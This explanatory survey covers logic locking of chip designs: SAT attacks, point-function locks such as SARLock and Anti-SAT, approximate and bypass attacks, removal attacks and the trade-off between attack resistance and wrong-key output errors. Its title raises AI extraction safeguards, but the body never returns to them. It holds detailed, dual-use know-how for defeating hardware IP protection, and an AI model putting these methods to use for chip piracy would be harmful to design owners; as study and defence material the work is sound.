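# The trade-off between attack resistance and output errors in logic locking, and whether it holds for AI safeguards against extraction

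## What are logic locking and the SAT attack?

Logic locking protects the design of a computer chip. The designer adds inputs to the circuit, and the chip computes its intended function only when those inputs carry a secret string of bits, the key. Some locks, known as point-function locks, make the key extremely slow to find by querying a working chip. They resist this attack because a wrong key causes errors on very few inputs, but that also means a pirate can use a chip with a wrong key nearly as it is. Does every lock that resists the attack have this weakness, and do AI companies' safeguards against extraction (querying a model to obtain something its provider means to withhold) have a comparable drawback for ordinary users?

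A lock that corrupts many outputs when given a wrong key is stronger against a pirate who loads a random key, but weaker against an attacker who can compare the locked design with a working chip, because every error gives that attacker evidence about the key.

### Why designers lock circuits

A chip factory, or foundry, costs billions of dollars, and many companies that design chips do not own one. They send the finished layout to a contract manufacturer, often abroad. With that layout, the manufacturer can make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the surplus. In *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021) consider this abuse the most concerning. The manufacturer can also work back from the layout to the netlist, the full list of logic gates and the wires between them, and reuse the design as its own.

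Buyers can steal a design too. *IP Protection and Supply Chain Security through Logic Obfuscation* (Shamsi, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how a buyer can open the package, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph the layers and rebuild the netlist from the images. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Logic Encryption* (2014) put the semiconductor industry's losses from these kinds of attacks at about $4 billion a year.

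The first significant locking scheme was *EPIC* (2008), in which a chip doesn't work until it is activated with an external key that only the holder of the design rights can generate. EPIC inserts extra gates, called key gates, at random places in the netlist. Each key gate takes an ordinary wire and a key bit as its inputs. An XOR gate passes the wire's signal unchanged when the key bit is 0 and inverts it when the bit is 1; an XNOR gate does the reverse. With the correct key, the added gates have no effect on the circuit's function. A wrong bit gives a wire the opposite of its correct value, and that error may or may not reach an output. Designers can also add inverters next to the key gates so that a gate's type doesn't reveal its correct key bit.

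The foundry never receives the key. It makes the locked chips and sends them to the designer, who writes the key into a tamper-proof memory on each one and then blows the fuses that would let anyone read it out. Any extra chips the foundry makes lack the key, so they are worthless if the lock works.

### What the attacker holds

Whether a lock is secure depends on what the attacker has. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who has only the locked netlist from one who also has a working chip. The SAT attack requires both. The attacker gets the netlist from the foundry's layout or by taking a chip apart, and buys the working chip, which already contains the correct key, on the open market. The working chip serves as an oracle. The attacker can apply any number of inputs and read the correct outputs, but cannot read the key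 memory or probe the internal wires. According to Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, the main locking schemes are all advertised as secure under this model.

These demands are modest, since a foundry that makes a successful product can buy one. The model simplifies by treating the circuit as combinational, meaning that its outputs depend only on its present inputs, whereas almost all real chips also store values from one clock cycle to the next. Zhou, Jiang and Kong point out in *CycSAT* that the attacker therefore needs access to the scan chain, the test circuitry through which an engineer can set and read the stored values. Without it, the attacker needs a variant that follows the circuit over many clock cycles. Shamsi and colleagues report that this variant still defeated large test circuits, though much more slowly.

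### Boolean satisfiability

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to find values that make the whole formula true, or to prove that none exist. *Logic Locking* (Guin and Subramanyan, 2019) gives the example (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), which is satisfied when a is true and b is false, whatever c is. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and in the worst case the problem is very hard, but modern solver programs regularly handle practical formulas with millions of variables.

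Any circuit can be translated into such a formula, and the formula is not much larger than the circuit. Each wire becomes a variable and each gate becomes a few clauses. For example, an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c), which is true exactly when c equals a AND b. C(X, K, Y) denotes the formula for a whole locked circuit, which is true when the circuit, given input X and key K, produces output Y.

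### The attack, step by step

Guin and Subramanyan explain why it is not enough for an attacker with an oracle and a solver to query random inputs and use the solver to find a key that fits all the answers. Some inputs produce the same output under every key, so querying them reveals nothing about the key. Two keys can also agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next one, so the attacker can't know when to stop.

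Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, solved both problems by using the solver to choose the queries. El Massad and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of attack, according to *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017).

1. The attacker takes two copies of the locked circuit, feeds both the same input X, and gives each its own unknown key. The solver looks for values that satisfy C(X, K₁, Y₁) ∧ C(X, K₂, Y₂) ∧ (Y₁ ≠ Y₂). Any solution contains a distinguishing input, one on which two keys that are still possible give different outputs.
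2. The attacker applies this input to the oracle and records the correct output.
3. The attacker adds a condition to the formula: both keys must reproduce the recorded answer. This eliminates every key that gives any other output on that input, including keys the solver never named. At least one key must go, since the two in the solution disagreed and cannot both have been right.
4. The solver searches again under the enlarged formula, and the loop repeats.
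5. At some point the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable. No distinguishing input is left, and any key that fits all the recorded answers is a correct one.

Random querying lacks the last step. The true key agrees with the oracle on every input, so no answer can eliminate it. If no input separates any two of the surviving keys, they all compute the same function as the true key. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the attack always ends with a correct key, given enough time.

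The key the SAT attack finds need not be the one the designer chose. When Thornton locked an eight-bit adder with 24 randomly placed key gates, 8,192 keys remained after the attack. These keys were all functionally equivalent, so no further query could have ruled any of them out, and 13 of the 24 key bits added no protection.

### A three-bit example

Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, trace the attack on a circuit small enough to check by hand. The circuit has four inputs and one output, and when unlocked, it outputs 1 only if all four inputs are 1. Its three key gates allow eight possible keys, and the correct one is 001. The table lists the locked circuit's output under each key for the three inputs the solver chose.

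| Key | Input 1111 | Input 1101 | Input 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **001 (correct)** | **1** | **0** | **0** |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first distinguishing input is 1111, for which the oracle returns 1. This eliminates the four keys that give 0, leaving 001, 100, 110 and 111. On the second input, 1101, the oracle returns 0, which eliminates 110 and 111. The two remaining keys give different outputs on the third input, 0111. The oracle returns 0 and key 100 gives 1, so only 001 is left. The fourth call to the solver finds no distinguishing input, and the attack ends.

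Zhong and Guin treat each answer as an equation in the unknown key bits. The first answer, for example, shows that the first key bit is 0 exactly when the second is 0 and the third is 1. Each equation rules out all the keys that violate it, so the attacker doesn't have to go through the wrong keys one at a time.

Some answers eliminate far more keys than others. In a second example, with a four-bit key, the first answer eliminates only two of the sixteen keys, and the second eliminates thirteen of the remaining fourteen. This happens because an OR gate drives the output. Three combinations of the gate's inputs produce a 1, so the attacker learns little from seeing one. An output of 0 is possible only if both inputs are 0, so the attacker learns about both halves of the circuit at once.

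### The fall of the early locks

Before 2015, designers wanted a wrong key to corrupt much of a circuit's output. *Logic Encryption* set the target at half of all output bits wrong and gave a counting argument for it. If Q of N output bits are wrong, a pirate trying to repair the output has to consider every way of choosing Q bits out of N, and that number is largest when Q is N/2. If every bit were wrong, the lock would give no protection, because the pirate could invert them all. Later work more often uses output corruptibility, which measures wrong outputs rather than wrong bits. It is the share of inputs on which a locked circuit with a wrong key gives a wrong output, averaged over wrong keys. A lock that meets the 50% target has an output corruptibility of at least one half.

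The same work assumed that the foundry has no correct input-output pairs, because the designer locks the circuit before sending it to the foundry. But an attacker can get as many pairs as they want by buying one working chip. Rajendran and colleagues had already used such a chip as an oracle in 2012. Their attack used methods from chip testing to carry one key bit at a time to an output where the attacker could read it. The remedy was strong logic locking, which places key gates so that they interfere with one another and the attacker can't isolate a single bit.

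That remedy did not help against an attack that reasons about all the key bits together. Subramanyan and colleagues tried their attack on six published locking proposals and found all six vulnerable, recovering the key for 418 of 441 locked circuits (95%). Zhou and colleagues recall that this result surprised many people in the field. They say the attack succeeded mainly because many distinguishing inputs exclude a very large number of wrong keys, although each has to exclude only one.

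High corruption makes the number large. Imagine a grid with a row for every wrong key and a column for every input, and a mark wherever that key gives a wrong output on that input. Output corruptibility is the share of squares with a mark. The marks in a column show which keys a query on that input eliminates. A designer who wants to frustrate pirates adds marks to the rows, but this also adds marks to the columns, so the average query eliminates more keys. At a corruptibility of one half, it eliminates half of all wrong keys. If the errors of different keys are reasonably well mixed, an attacker can then find a 128-bit key after about 128 queries, whereas trying every key would take 2¹²⁸ attempts.

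Measurements by Zhong and Guin support this. They found that the number of rounds grows roughly linearly with key length, not exponentially as designers had hoped. On one standard test circuit with strong logic locking, the attack needed 76 rounds for a 192-bit key. A longer key sometimes helped the attacker. On part of another circuit, the attack took 138 rounds with a 76-bit key and 98 with a 77-bit key. Key length had been the usual argument for security, but *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) states that the size of the key space is not an adequate measure of it. The number of queries doesn't fully determine how long the attack takes either. On a multiplier circuit that is notoriously hard for solvers, the attack needed a modest number of queries but spent most of its time on the final solver call, proving that no distinguishing input remained.

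Against some of these locks, the attacker hardly needs a solver to choose the queries. Thornton also locked the eight-bit adder in the style of strong logic locking and queried it at random. Of about 16.8 million possible keys, 131,072 remained after the first answer, 12,288 after the second and 48 after the third. After eight answers, only the correct key remained. On seven of eight published test circuits with 32-bit keys, a typical random input eliminated at least 87% of a sample of keys. On the eighth, the figure was only 19%, and half the inputs Thornton tried eliminated no keys.

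Designers responded with point-function locks, in which each answer reveals as little as possible. With one of these locks on the same adder, Thornton's count of possible keys fell by exactly one per query, so 16,776,916 of the original 16,777,216 keys remained after 300 queries.

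## Why do SARLock and Anti-SAT need so many queries to break, and what do they give up?

SARLock and Anti-SAT, two locks from 2016, limit each query to eliminating at most a tiny share of the wrong keys. Both do this with a point function, which outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues give the example of a password checker, which accepts one string and rejects the rest, in *Removal Attacks on Logic Locking and Camouflaging Techniques*.

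Both locks leave the original circuit unchanged and add a small block beside it. The block compares the chip's input with the loaded key and produces a flip signal. An XOR gate inverts one of the circuit's outputs whenever this signal is 1.

### SARLock

*SARLock* (Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues) flips the output when the input X equals the loaded key K and K is not the correct key K*. In symbols, flip = (X = K) ∧ (K ≠ K*). A comparator checks whether X equals K, and separate logic, called the mask, keeps the flip signal at 0 when the key is correct.

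The table shows the lock with three input bits, three key bits and the correct key 110. A cross marks a wrong output.

| Key | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 001 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 010 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 011 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 100 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
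| 101 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **110 (correct)** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 111 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Each of the seven wrong keys gives the wrong output on one of the eight inputs, so the output corruptibility is 1/8. No column has more than one cross. Suppose the solver picks the input 011. The oracle returns the true output, key 011 gives the opposite, and the other seven keys give the same output as the oracle, so the query eliminates only key 011. Each later query also eliminates only one key, so the attacker needs seven queries to get from eight keys to one.

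A lucky choice of input can't shorten the attack on SARLock. The SARLock patent, *System, method and computer-accessible medium for satisfiability attack resistant logic locking* (Sinanoglu, Yasin and Rajendra, 2020), contrasts SARLock with an ordinary three-bit lock on which the solver happened to need four queries. One of those four inputs would have eliminated all seven wrong keys if the solver had tried it first.

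With n key bits, the attack needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries, and a wrong key produces a wrong output for one input in 2ⁿ. For a 64-bit key, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ queries and an error rate of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

SARLock's inventors measured the growth on 11 test circuits. With a 10-bit key, the attack took 1,023 queries on every circuit and finished in about a minute. With 14 bits, it took 16,383 queries and between 1.7 and 3.4 hours. The attack broke strong logic locking with the same key lengths in 3 to 13 queries and less than a second. Attack time against SARLock grew faster than the number of queries, roughly three- to fourfold with each added key bit, presumably because each recorded answer makes the solver's formula longer.

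The lock needs relatively little hardware. Its inventors count n + 1 XOR or XNOR gates and 2n + 1 AND gates, or 194 gates for a 64-bit key. The mask is harder to design because its gates contain the correct key, which the designer has to disguise. Sinanoglu and colleagues describe a disguise that is provably secure under a standard cryptographic assumption, but it requires arithmetic on 1,024-bit numbers, and they consider the circuit too large to be practical.

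### Anti-SAT

Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Anti-SAT*, avoid storing the correct key in the logic. Their key has two halves, K₁ and K₂, each as long as the block's input. The block flips the output when the input matches the first half and does not match the second: flip = (X = K₁) ∧ (X ≠ K₂). If the halves are identical, the two conditions can never both hold, so every key with identical halves is correct. (In the published circuit, a key half matches when it is the bitwise inverse of the input, which makes no difference to the counting.)

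A three-bit input requires a six-bit key, which gives 64 possible keys. The eight keys with identical halves are correct, and the other 56 are wrong. Each wrong key causes an error on only one input, the one that matches its first half. A query therefore eliminates the seven keys whose first half matches the input and whose second half differs from it. Each input eliminates a different seven keys, so eliminating all 56 takes eight queries.

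The general proof counts keys the same way. There are 2²ⁿ − 2ⁿ wrong keys and each query eliminates at most 2ⁿ − 1 of them, so the attack needs at least 2ⁿ queries. Each query eliminates far more keys than it does against SARLock, but there are correspondingly more keys to eliminate. Anti-SAT needs twice as many key bits as SARLock for the same resistance, so matching a 64-bit SARLock takes 128 bits. A 64-bit Anti-SAT key has two 32-bit halves and requires only about 4.3 billion queries.

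In Xie and Srivastava's experiments, the attack took 255 queries for halves of 8 bits, 4,095 for 12 bits and 16,383 for 14 bits, each within one query of the formula. With halves of 16 bits, it had not finished after ten hours. These figures assume the block can receive every combination of input bits. When the researchers attached a 12-bit block to random wires inside a circuit, the average fell to 1,748 queries, because signals on internal wires are often correlated and some combinations never reach the block.

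### What a wrong key costs a pirate

A foundry that wants to sell surplus chips can load a random key into either lock instead of running the SAT attack. It needs no working chip to query, no solver and no knowledge of how the lock works. A chip with a 64-bit SARLock and a random key would make a mistake about once every 585 years if it processed a billion random inputs per second.

The designers of both locks knew this. Xie and Srivastava concede that the chip may still work correctly for "many" inputs without the key. Sinanoglu and colleagues describe a "dichotomy" between the number of queries an attack needs and the amount of output corruption, and leave designers to balance the two for their application. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) says more bluntly that these locks tend to expose a close approximation of the correct circuit.

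Xie and Srivastava measured the effect of trying to restore some of the corruption. In the standard block, the function that recognises a match outputs 1 for only one combination of its inputs. They replaced it with functions that output 1 for p of the 65,536 combinations. A random key then produces wrong outputs for a fraction (p/65,536) × (1 − p/65,536) of inputs.

| p | Share of inputs with a wrong output | Queries needed | Time |
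|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% | not finished | over 10 hours |
| 81 | 0.12% | 10,675 | 4.6 hours |
| 2,187 | 3.2% | 901 | 3 minutes |
| 30,375 | 25% | 273 | 3 seconds |

At p = 81, a pirated chip would still produce the correct output for more than 99.8% of inputs, and the SAT attack already succeeds within a few hours.

Whether low corruption counts as a failure depends on what the lock is for. In *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes*, Shamsi, Meade and colleagues (2018) point out that if only a perfect copy counted as a break, comparing the input with one long key would be enough to secure any chip, which they consider far from what people expect of locking. A pirate wants chips that customers will accept, and for many products a chip that errs once in centuries is as good as a perfect one.

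### Compound locks

A compound lock raises the error rate by adding a conventional high-error lock to a point function, with separate key bits for each. A random key will almost certainly get the conventional bits wrong and corrupt much of the output, while the point function keeps the SAT attack from finishing.

Sinanoglu and colleagues combined SARLock with strong logic locking and used the conventional key to scramble the SARLock key. They argued that the attacker then faces a circular problem. Finding the SARLock key requires the conventional key to undo the scrambling, but finding the conventional key requires running the SAT attack on a circuit whose output also depends on the SARLock key. Extrapolating from smaller cases, they estimated that a 64-bit compound key, with 32 bits for SARLock, would take about 100 years to find. Xie and Srivastava also prescribed a conventional lock alongside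 Anti-SAT.

In their own data, though, the conventional lock added at most 15 queries to the thousands that SARLock already required. Xu and Shakya (2017) explain why by splitting the keys into those with the conventional bits right and those with them wrong. With 14 bits for each lock, there are about 268 million keys, and only 16,384 of them have the conventional bits right. The others err on many inputs, so a few queries eliminate them. The attack spends nearly all its time on the remaining keys, but by then the attacker already has a key good enough for piracy, because each remaining key errs on at most one input.

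The SAT attack continues until no distinguishing input is left, even if the remaining keys produce different outputs for only one input.

### Stopping early: AppSAT and Double DIP

Shamsi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Appsat*, changed the SAT attack's stopping rule. AppSAT is an approximate attack, meaning it accepts a copy that is right on nearly all inputs. It runs the ordinary SAT attack but pauses at intervals, takes a key that fits all the answers so far, and tests it on random inputs. If the key gives a wrong output, AppSAT adds the correct answer to the formula as a condition. If the estimated error stays below a threshold for several checks in a row, the attack ends and returns that key.

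Shamsi and colleagues tested this on 71 benchmark circuits locked with Anti-SAT and randomly placed key gates. AppSAT paused every 12 rounds to try 50 random inputs. It recovered the conventional part of the key exactly in 68 of the 71 circuits (41 of 43 combinational and 27 of 28 sequential) and never needed more than 1,200 queries. It failed on circuits that already contained a low-error block, such as a large tree of AND gates, which hid some of the key bits. The circuits it recovered in those cases were still highly accurate approximations.

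The attack reduces the compound lock to the point function alone because, at the start, almost every input separates some pair of keys, as the SARLock table shows. The point function therefore hardly restricts the solver, which can pick inputs that are informative about the conventional lock, and the attack proceeds almost as if the point function were absent.

The solver sometimes gets stuck eliminating point-function keys one by one. The random tests help because a key with a wrong conventional part gives wrong outputs often enough for a few random inputs to expose it. Shamsi and colleagues found that, on small circuits with nine inputs, Anti-SAT greatly slowed the ordinary attack's progress towards an accurate key. Adding ten random queries per round removed much of the delay.

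Shen, Rezaei and Zhou point out in *A Comparative Investigation of Approximate Attacks on Logic Encryptions* that with ten random queries added to each round, AppSAT makes eleven times as many queries to the real chip per round as the ordinary SAT attack. When they gave both attacks the same number of queries, AppSAT solved 29 of 36 cases and the ordinary SAT attack, cut off at that point, solved 27. This makes AppSAT look less impressive, but it also makes compound locks look weaker, because an attacker can do nearly as well by stopping the 2015 SAT attack early.

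Shen and Zhou's *Double DIP* describes an attack with a stopping rule made for SARLock. The attack uses only queries that are certain to eliminate at least two wrong keys. Such queries exist while conventional key bits remain unsolved. Once only SARLock bits are left, no query can eliminate more than one key, so the attack ends with a circuit that is wrong on one or very few inputs.

This rule is easy to defeat. Shamsi and colleagues note that adding one key bit with no effect on the circuit duplicates every key, so every query then eliminates at least two keys. Anti-SAT defeats the rule without an extra bit because each query already eliminates a large group of keys. AppSAT doesn't depend on how many keys a query eliminates, so neither the extra bit nor Anti-SAT stops it.

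Shen, Rezaei and Zhou, in *SAT-based Bit-flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions*, use a solver to flip key bits and sort them into two groups, then attack each lock separately. In *Provably-Secure Logic Locking* (Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues), three of SARLock's creators reached a similar conclusion about their own proposal, finding that simply putting locks together does not combine the locks' strengths.

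### Correcting the last error

An approximate key leaves the attacker with a chip that errs on one input. If that is unacceptable, the attacker can correct the error with what Xu and Shakya call the bypass attack. The attacker picks two wrong keys and uses the solver to find the inputs on which they disagree. For SARLock, there are only two. The attacker queries the oracle to learn which key errs on which input, then keeps one key and adds a small circuit that detects its bad input and flips the output back.

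Xu and Shakya found the inputs in less than two seconds on every circuit they tested. For a circuit with N inputs and one affected output, the correction takes about 2N gates, which added about 1% to the area of some of the larger circuits. The corrected circuits were often smaller than the locked ones, because fixing the key permanently let the design software delete much of the lock. For SARLock combined with a conventional lock, they first ran an attack like Double DIP, which took between 442 and 820 queries on three circuits, and then applied the same correction.

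The bypass circuit grows with the number of inputs on which a wrong key errs, because it has to detect each of them. This gives the designer a reason to want more errors, but more errors make the SAT attack easier. Xu and Shakya found a partial solution by attaching Anti-SAT to random internal wires. Some pairs of keys then produced different outputs on more than 50,000 inputs, too many for a small bypass circuit to correct. But this placement also weakens Anti-SAT against the SAT attack.

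Shamsi and colleagues mention a cruder method that needs no oracle. The pirate builds three copies of the circuit into the chip, gives each a different random key, and takes the majority output. Different wrong keys almost always cause errors on different inputs, so when one copy is wrong, the other two outvote it. The chip is larger and slower than the original.

### Removing the lock

Removal attacks don't require the key. SARLock and Anti-SAT leave the original circuit intact and connect to it at a single point, so an attacker who finds the flip signal can fix it at 0 and discard the locking block. SARLock has little protection against this because an attacker can follow the key wires through the netlist to the output.

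Anti-SAT is better hidden, but the property that slows the SAT attack also helps attackers find it. Its block contains an AND gate that outputs 1 only when the input matches K₁ and a NAND gate that outputs 0 only when the input matches K₂. If K₁ and K₂ are 16 bits each, the AND gate outputs 0 on all but one of the 65,536 possible inputs, and the NAND gate outputs 1 on all but one. Both outputs feed the gate that produces the flip signal, and very few gates in ordinary circuits have inputs so strongly biased in opposite directions.

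Yasin and colleagues built an attack that searches the netlist for this bias and needs no working chip. On 16 of 17 circuits, the bias alone was enough to identify the right gate. On the other, it left three candidates, and counting the key wires leading to each one revealed which was right. The search took seconds on most circuits and about an hour and a half on the largest, which had more than 200,000 gates. Longer keys made the search easier because they make the bias more extreme. With 64-bit key halves, every circuit had only one candidate.

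A designer could weaken the bias by choosing p near the middle of its range, but the SAT attack then takes seconds. The designer can instead insert extra key gates inside the block, which hides the bias without adding errors. Yasin and colleagues countered this with a second attack that starts by running AppSAT. As it runs, the conventional key bits settle on fixed values while many of the Anti-SAT bits keep changing. The attacker traces the changing bits to the gate where they meet and removes the block there.

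Hiding the block is therefore a separate problem from choosing how often it causes errors, and it may be solvable. Xie and Srivastava proposed replacing parts of the design with programmable tables and tangling the wires between the lock and the circuit, which makes the chip somewhat larger and slower. Later locks remove part of the original function from the chip, so deleting the lock leaves a faulty circuit. Neither approach stops a pirate who is willing to use a random wrong key, unless wrong keys also cause more errors.

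### When a rare error matters

Sinanoglu and colleagues reply that the number of errors is a poor measure of the damage. In a microprocessor's control unit, one flipped bit can disrupt the whole sequence of operations that follows. They suggest using SARLock especially on controllers, which are typically the most valuable part of a processor's design and take up about 1% of the processor's area.

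This is a good argument about how much damage an error can do, but it doesn't make the error any more likely. With a 64-bit comparator and varied inputs, the damaging input may never occur during the life of the chip. A 14-bit comparator in a busy controller might receive its damaging input within microseconds, but the SAT attack breaks a 14-bit SARLock in a few hours. Real inputs are not uniformly random, so a wrong key could happen to match a common input and cause frequent errors. The pirate would probably notice the errors in testing and could load another key.

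The reply is stronger where the designer knows which inputs matter. Yasin and colleagues cite processors with restricted memory addresses, network routers that treat certain address ranges specially, and intrusion detection systems that look for particular patterns. A copy that failed on only those inputs could be worthless. SARLock and Anti-SAT can't guarantee errors on those inputs, because the loaded key determines where the error falls and the pirate chooses the key. Yasin and colleagues use these examples to argue for a different lock that lets the designer choose the protected inputs. Liu and colleagues later designed a lock whose errors are meant to strongly affect the application the chip runs.

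Rare errors can also do harm without protecting the designer. Shen and colleagues argue that an approximate attack is worse than an exact one. The pirate can still sell the chips at a profit, since buyers will rarely see a wrong output, but each chip contains a hidden fault that could crash the system that uses it. The buyer bears that risk, so it does little to deter the pirate.

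## Does every logic lock face the same trade-off?

Liu and colleagues' proof does not establish their claim that the trade-off between attack resistance and output errors holds for every logic lock. It gives a minimum number of queries for locks with a low average error, provided the lock spreads its errors fairly evenly over the inputs. It gives no maximum for locks with a high average error, and designers have built several such locks that require exponentially many queries. In most of these locks, however, some wrong keys cause errors often and others almost never. The SAT attack quickly eliminates the keys that often cause errors, and a pirate can use one of the others.

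### The theorem

Liu and colleagues define two error rates using the earlier grid, where each row is a wrong key, each column is an input, and each mark is a wrong output. The key error rate is the share of inputs for which a given wrong key produces a wrong output (the marked share of its row). The input error rate is the share of wrong keys that produce a wrong output for a given input (the marked share of its column).

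Output corruptibility is the average key error rate over all wrong keys. It always equals the average input error rate over all inputs, because both averages are the number of marks divided by the number of squares. With W wrong keys, 2ⁿ inputs and M marks, this is M/(W × 2ⁿ), which Liu and colleagues call γ.

A query eliminates the keys marked in its column. An average column has γW marks, and some may belong to keys already eliminated, so an average query eliminates at most γW keys. The attack has to eliminate all W keys. Liu and colleagues conclude that the expected number of queries is at least W/(γW), or 1/γ.

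For the three-bit SARLock, γ is 1/8, so the bound is eight. The attack makes seven queries, one for each wrong key, followed by a final solver call that finds no distinguishing input. The total is eight only if that last call counts. The query count and the bound differ because of the input 110. Every wrong key gives the correct output on 110, which lowers the average, but the solver never selects this input because it can't distinguish between any two keys.

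### What the theorem leaves open

In their proof, Liu and colleagues treat the inputs the solver chooses as typical of all inputs, but they may not be. Suppose a lock has 64 input bits, and every wrong key produces an incorrect output on the same single input and no other. The average error is 2⁻⁶⁴, so the bound is 2⁶⁴ queries. But that input is the only distinguishing input, and querying it once eliminates every wrong key. Thornton's measurements showed that errors can be unevenly spread across inputs in ordinary locks too.

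A bound that doesn't need this assumption uses the highest input error rate instead of the average, because no query can eliminate a larger share of the wrong keys. For the three-bit SARLock, the highest rate is 1/7, so the bound is seven queries, which is exactly how many the attack makes. SARLock and Anti-SAT resist the attack because their errors are both rare and evenly spread.

For locks with many errors, Liu and colleagues' bound is too low to matter. At an average error of one half, it is only two queries. In Xie and Srivastava's measurements on variants of Anti-SAT, the attack made far more queries than the bound. At an error of 0.12%, it made 10,675 queries against a bound of about 810, and at 25% it made 273 against a bound of 4. The number of queries did fall as errors rose, but the theorem doesn't require this.

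Compound locks can combine high output error with attack resistance. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* describes a combination of SARLock and a lock that produces more errors. The combination has an average error of at least 48%, and an attack still needs at least 16,384 queries.

A firmer limit applies to individual keys, because a lock can require exponentially many queries only if some of its wrong keys almost never err. The average error rate can still be high if most of the others err often. If every wrong key erred on at least 1% of inputs, each random query would have at least a 1% chance of eliminating any particular wrong key. With a 64-bit key, 5,000 random queries would then eliminate all the wrong keys with a probability above 99%, and an attacker can always add random queries to the SAT attack, as AppSAT does. This argument counts only queries and ignores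 the computing time needed to find a key that fits the answers.

*Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* therefore also rates locks by the lowest error rate of any wrong key and by the smallest number of queries that could eliminate every wrong key, rather than the number an attacker should expect to make. Finding that minimum exactly is very hard, so the paper estimates it with a program that always picks the input that eliminates the most remaining keys.

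### Stripped-functionality locking

Liu and colleagues set out to generalise a trade-off that was already explicit in stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL). *Provably-Secure Logic Locking*, by Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues, proposed this method, in which the designer chooses input patterns to protect and alters the circuit to give the wrong output on them. A separate restore unit compares the input with the key and corrects those outputs when the key is right. An attacker who deletes the restore unit gets a circuit that still fails on the protected patterns.

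In the SFLL-flex version, the designer protects c patterns, each of which fixes k input bits. A wrong key produces incorrect outputs for a fraction c/2ᵏ of inputs. The SAT attack finds the correct key within q queries with probability q × 2^⌈log₂ c⌉/2ᵏ, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. When c is a power of two, this probability is qc/2ᵏ, so doubling the number of protected patterns doubles both the error rate and the attacker's chance of success. The table applies these formulas to 32-bit patterns and an attacker who makes 2²⁰ (about a million) queries.

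| Protected patterns | Inputs with a wrong output | Chance of finding the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.02% |
| 32 | 1 in 134 million | 0.8% |
| 1,024 | 1 in 4.2 million | 25% |

Even in the last row, a pirated chip would give wrong outputs for very few inputs, and the attacker already has a one in four chance of finding the key.

The formula for the attacker's chance assumes that the solver picks inputs at random. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* warns against relying on this assumption, using the example of a three-bit lock with one protected input. Each wrong key gives a wrong output for the protected input and one other, so the average error is 1/4 and Liu and colleagues' bound is four queries. Picking inputs at random would take about 4.4 queries on average. A solver that starts with the protected input needs only one, because every wrong key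 gives a wrong output there.

Real solvers seem to find the protected inputs sooner than random choice would. The same paper tested SFLL-HD, a version whose restore unit counts how many bits of the input differ from the key and acts when the count equals a chosen number. When that number was close to zero, the random-choice model predicted up to about 200 times as many queries as the attack made. Settings that raised SFLL-HD's average error also gave some wrong keys a lower error rate, which helps an attacker who wants only an approximate copy.

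### A locked processor

Liu and colleagues then looked for an SFLL setting that could protect a working processor. They locked the multiplier of a 32-bit 80386, its largest combinational component, and simulated the processor with approximate keys loaded. Whenever the key would make the multiplier's output wrong, the simulator replaced that output with a random value. The processor ran nine general programs from a standard benchmark suite and five image-recognition tasks. The image tasks were harder to disrupt because machine-learning models tolerate many small errors.

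Researchers found no good setting for SFLL, because the damage from wrong keys fell as its resistance to the SAT attack rose. With a wrong key, the most error-tolerant programs lost a visible amount of accuracy only when the attack could break the lock in roughly 1,000 queries or fewer, which takes minutes.

This experiment supports the trade-off better than the theorem does, because it measures the effect on a pirate's customers rather than the share of all possible inputs that produce wrong outputs. But it covers only one family of locks in one component. The damage also depends on how often a program uses the inputs for which the key produces wrong outputs, and Liu and colleagues based the design of their own lock on that fact.

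### Putting the errors where they matter

Strong Anti-SAT extends Anti-SAT with a block that treats a few critical inputs differently. The designer picks these m inputs because they matter most to the programs the chip will run. The lock divides the wrong keys evenly among the critical inputs, so each wrong key causes an error on at least one of them, and each critical input exposes 1/m of the wrong keys. On each remaining input, only one wrong key in 2ⁿ causes an error.

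Liu and colleagues chose the critical inputs for machine learning by corrupting every multiplication that involved one particular value and measuring how much accuracy the model lost. Different models have similarly distributed parameters, so values that matter to one tend to matter to others. For the general programs, they chose among inputs that occurred in all of them. In simulation, wrong keys then substantially damaged both kinds of program.

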